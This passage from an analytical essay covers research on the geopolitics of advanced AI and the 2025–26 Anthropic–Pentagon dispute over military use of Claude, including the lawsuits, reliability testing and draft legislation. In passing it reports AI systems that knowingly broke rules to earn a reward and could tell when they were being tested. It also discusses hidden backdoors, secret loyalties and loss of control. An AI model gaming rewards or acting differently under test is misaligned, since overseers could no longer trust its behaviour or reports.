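The first four findings are the core of the new work, and none of their main arguments needed a recent model. The theory in *The Manhattan Trap* draws on books and articles by Thomas Schelling (1960), Robert Jervis (1978) and Kenneth Waltz (1979), as well as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Fearon's objections to a disarming strike would also have made sense in 2015.

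The other three needed later evidence of problems that were only possibilities in 2015. *Against Racing to AGI* cites tests in which Rivera and colleagues found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in language models. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that users can manipulate leading AI systems. They also cite systems that knowingly broke rules to earn a reward, and others that could tell when someone was testing them.

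The finding about sabotage is the most useful to a government, and it was also the easiest to get wrong. Someone who expected a small team with ordinary computers to build the first superintelligence would have concluded that rivals could neither detect nor stop the project, and that inspections were hopeless too. A careful researcher could still have worked out both that case and the one where rivals could detect and stop the project, and explained what would determine which one occurred. Governments would then have known what to look for as the technology developed.

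These arguments were less obvious in 2015 than they may seem now. Much of the new work replies to a public case for racing that hardly existed then. Aschenbrenner published his version of that case in June 2024, and that November a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build general AI. *The Manhattan Trap* appeared the next month. This suggests that researchers had earlier lacked an opposing case to answer and an audience for their arguments, more than they had lacked evidence.

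They had also lacked money. RAND's work on the geopolitics of general AI has since received gifts made or recommended by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and others, including the funder that noted the gap in 2015.

Several questions that the earlier papers left open now have at least tentative answers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a threatened state would act when its rival's AI began to do research by itself. Forethought gives reasons to think that nobody could make a leader with an obedient army give up power. It is harder to work out on paper how officials would behave under pressure, so researchers have started to use simulations. In March 2025, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced an AI equal to a million of the best programmers. RAND now runs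 exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants act as a committee of the National Security Council and recommend a response. RAND could have run an exercise like this in 2015, because it needs a plausible story and a few people who know how such committees work.

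## What did the shortage of analysis cost when armed forces adopted advanced models?

In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense failed to agree on what the armed forces could do with the company's AI. More research would probably not have prevented this, because they disagreed mainly about who should decide. But it could have given them a way to test whether a model was reliable enough to control a weapon. It might also have drawn attention to the planning of military operations, a use that neither side disputed.

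### How the dispute developed

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War) signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and relies largely on undisputed facts.

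That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic's policy for defence customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei, who had advised GiveWell in 2015 and now ran Anthropic, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

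The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful military operations. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

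According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders also said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He took this as a demand for an approval role in operations. His worry was reasonable, because a commander under attack may not have time for a phone call, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control beyond its usage policy.

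Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal determination came on 3 March. A day later, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

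### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures that month and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The statute in her case deals with the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. She found no reasonable basis to think Anthropic would do this, and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

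According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's petitions against its designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

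The judges had split two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). They warned that the ruling threatened all defence contractors. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably rehear the case.

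Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Even if Anthropic wins both cases, it may not get this work back.

### What the two sides could already have known

The Pentagon already had a definition of an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a Pentagon directive, last updated in January 2023, distinguished weapons that choose and attack targets alone from weapons that a person supervises and weapons that attack only what a person has selected. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require someone to approve each attack. An officer can meet the requirement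 by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then acts alone.

The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading model in such a weapon, so the two sides were arguing about a use it might want later.

Amodei and the Pentagon had no agreed test of reliability. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough, but the court's account of the negotiations mentions no error rate that would have satisfied either side. If an army makes 500 attacks a day and a model chooses the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, the army will make one mistaken attack every two days on average. To be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need roughly 3,000 independent trials without a mistake, because a model with exactly that error rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing them all correctly (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be as confident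 that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials without a mistake.

The trials also have to resemble the war the army will use the model in, including an enemy who tries to fool it. The supplier replaces each model with a newly trained one instead of updating it like ordinary software, so much of the testing must be repeated for each version. Earlier research could have worked out what level of error armies should accept, how to design the trials, and who should run them. The army and the supplier could then have signed a contract that permitted a particular use once a model had passed.

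Another dispute was about facts that engineers could have checked. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it can't change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. It also can't read what users type into the model. The government eventually conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

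But an opaque model is still a risk. In May, Katsas and another appeals judge, Neomi Rao, stressed how unpredictable such models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Michael had also worried about hidden biases and backdoors. The secret loyalties that Forethought described are a similar danger, and nobody can reliably rule them out. Pentagon officials had good reason to worry about these dangers with every supplier, including those that accepted their terms.

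Anthropic's limits could achieve little because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If officials had signed the contract and then ignored it, Anthropic might never have found out.

AI risk researchers had anticipated the struggle over who decides. Tomasik, Bostrom and Dafoe had all considered how governments might take over advanced AI projects, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a milder version of such a takeover. But predicting that a government will want control doesn't help a company decide which limits to insist on, or how to write an exception that works in an emergency.

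### The use that nobody disputed

According to Anthropic, defence and security agencies were using its models for intelligence analysis, simulation, cyber operations and operational planning. Neither of the company's two limits on their use covered planning, and the terms for planning were not in dispute. Amodei had warned GiveWell about automated military strategy eleven years earlier, and his company was now supplying an early form of it.

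This may have been a sensible choice. In 2026 Claude could help with planning but was far from outperforming a whole general staff, and officers could check its suggestions. A company that also objected to planning would have had even less chance of an agreement. But a clause that permits any lawful use applies however capable the model becomes. If Hegseth's rule stays in force, it will cover later models that plan much better than officers do, and a plan to disarm a rival may be legal under American law.

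Anthropic's argument about weapons would also get weaker as its models improved. Amodei said that autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence, but objected that AI was not reliable enough "today". A superhuman planner could be extremely reliable and still frighten another nuclear power into striking first. An argument for restricting it would have to address how other governments might react, which reliability tests don't measure.

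### Critics of the focus on existential risk

Some critics argue that the attention to superintelligence left military uses of AI understudied and also helped to justify them. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made the broadest case in their 2025 paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Engineers of nuclear and other dangerous systems work to established limits on how much risk society will accept. Khlaaf and West argued that AI companies and safety organisations had replaced these limits with looser, poorly defined ones. In their view, fear of speculative existential risks and of losing an arms race then made it easier to justify putting unproven models into military systems.

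In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, each side relied on its own judgment, Anthropic about what Claude could safely do and the Pentagon about what it needed. No public standard settled the matter. A traditional safety engineer would have asked both sides for an acceptable failure rate and evidence that the system met it.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to reconcile with the claim that concern about existential risk lowers military standards. The company has close links to the tradition behind that concern, and Hegseth attacked it for the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. Yet it risked a large part of its government business by insisting that its model was not reliable enough for a particular weapon. The Pentagon found it easier to work with the suppliers that, according to Hegseth, never raised the question. One dispute can't show how the whole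 field has influenced standards, especially since Khlaaf and West also blame the arms race, which companies and officials had promoted for commercial and strategic reasons.

In two papers on AI-powered weapons, published in 2024 and 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued that predicting the dangers of military AI requires fewer assumptions than predicting those of superintelligence, but that the military dangers had received less attention. Armies are already buying AI weapons, which could do harm simply by making mistakes or making it easier to go to war. A superintelligence would seize control only if AI greatly surpassed people, had the wrong goals, and could not be stopped.

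A danger that depends on fewer assumptions is more likely, but not necessarily worse. A researcher could accept the whole argument of Simmons-Edler and colleagues and still study superintelligence because it might kill everyone. Military use of superhuman AI requires an intermediate number of assumptions, since the AI must surpass people but need not have the wrong goals. By the same argument, it deserved attention before loss of control if its consequences were nearly as bad.

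Their 2025 paper also argued that broad policy can't address these risks unless it accounts for how AI models behave, and that AI researchers should be involved throughout rulemaking. A position paper in June 2026 asked AI researchers to lead work on arms control and verification (checking whether governments keep their promises). The Anthropic contract is a small example of why this work is needed. If a company can't tell how its own customer uses a model, a foreign government will find it even harder.

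### What better alignment would solve

The critics' examples come mostly from systems that armies already have or will have soon. The lack of a safety standard for target recognition is a serious problem, but it isn't evidence that failing to study superhuman planners has done harm. Nobody had such a planner in 2026, so any harm from neglecting them is still in the future. Readers can learn from the dispute how rules made for current models might carry over to superhuman ones.

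Alignment researchers can also argue that their work is useful to armies. A method for finding hidden goals in a model would help address Michael's fear of backdoors, and a model that was better at estimating its own uncertainty would make fewer targeting mistakes. Both would have been more useful to the Pentagon in 2026 than another essay on arms races. This is a good reply to critics who consider alignment research a distraction, but it applies only to harm the army wants to avoid. A model that reliably did whatever Hegseth ordered would have removed Anthropic's main objection to autonomous weapons without settling who should restrain him.

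Governments may also ignore outside analysis. The subsection on responsible AI in Hegseth's January memorandum included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". Before he designated Anthropic, the law required him to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the district court found nothing in the record about which alternatives his department had considered. A think tank's report is unlikely to have stopped officials who do not examine alternatives even when the law requires it.

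Michael's email of 4 March can support either view. If the two sides were "very close" on wording after the government had punished Anthropic, a lack of good wording was probably not the main obstacle. But if they really were close, a carefully drafted clause in December might have helped them agree before the deadline.

### Would earlier study have changed the rules?

The best evidence that published research influenced a contract would be a negotiator's draft that borrowed a test or an exception procedure from it, ideally compared with a contract written without such research to draw on. The best evidence for doctrine would be a revised directive that adopted a recommendation, along with an official's explanation of why. The published record of the dispute contains neither kind of evidence.

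There is some indirect evidence about laws. In April, the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. Senator Elissa Slotkin said "Congress is behind" when she introduced a bill in March, according to MeriTalk. The bill, summarised in her office's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance, and would ban autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation.

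On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill with new rules on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that they largely followed a bill that two senior Democrats had introduced only two days earlier, and that the Republican majority accepted them. The draft is not law, but it allows a rough comparison between subjects that came with prepared rules and subjects that did not:

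| Subject | Rules available before 2026 | Committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch by AI | A bipartisan proposal from 2023 | A complete ban |
| Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon's directive | Puts its review process into law and explains what human judgement requires |
| Use of AI to choose nuclear targets | None mentioned; a senator proposed a ban on 2 June 2026 | No ban |
| AI that plans military operations | None mentioned | No specific rule reported |

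This pattern is consistent with early work making later laws easier to write. The committee had very little time, and its most detailed or strictest rules covered subjects for which someone had prepared rules years before. But politics could also explain the pattern, since few politicians would defend letting a machine launch a nuclear missile, while many generals want AI to help choose targets. Four cases are too few to separate the two effects. The prepared rules also came from legislators and the Pentagon, not from researchers on existential risk.

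The draft also shows that good rules are not enough. It would require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final bill.

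The slightly earlier defence act for fiscal year 2026 is the best sign that officials were beginning to think further ahead. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that the act had nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up its adoption. One provision created an AI Futures Steering Committee, where senior Pentagon officials are to make policy on AI. One would need to know who proposed the committee, and whether its advice changes any directive, before counting it as a success for outside research.

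Founders Pledge says that it funded dialogues between the United States and China, which is a more direct attempt to influence governments. The most obvious possible result is the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that principle in 2022, so the dialogues can't have been the source of the American position, but they might have helped to persuade China. The funder's statement is evidence only that the talks took place. An account by a Chinese official, or an early draft of the wording from one of the meetings, would be good evidence that they influenced China.
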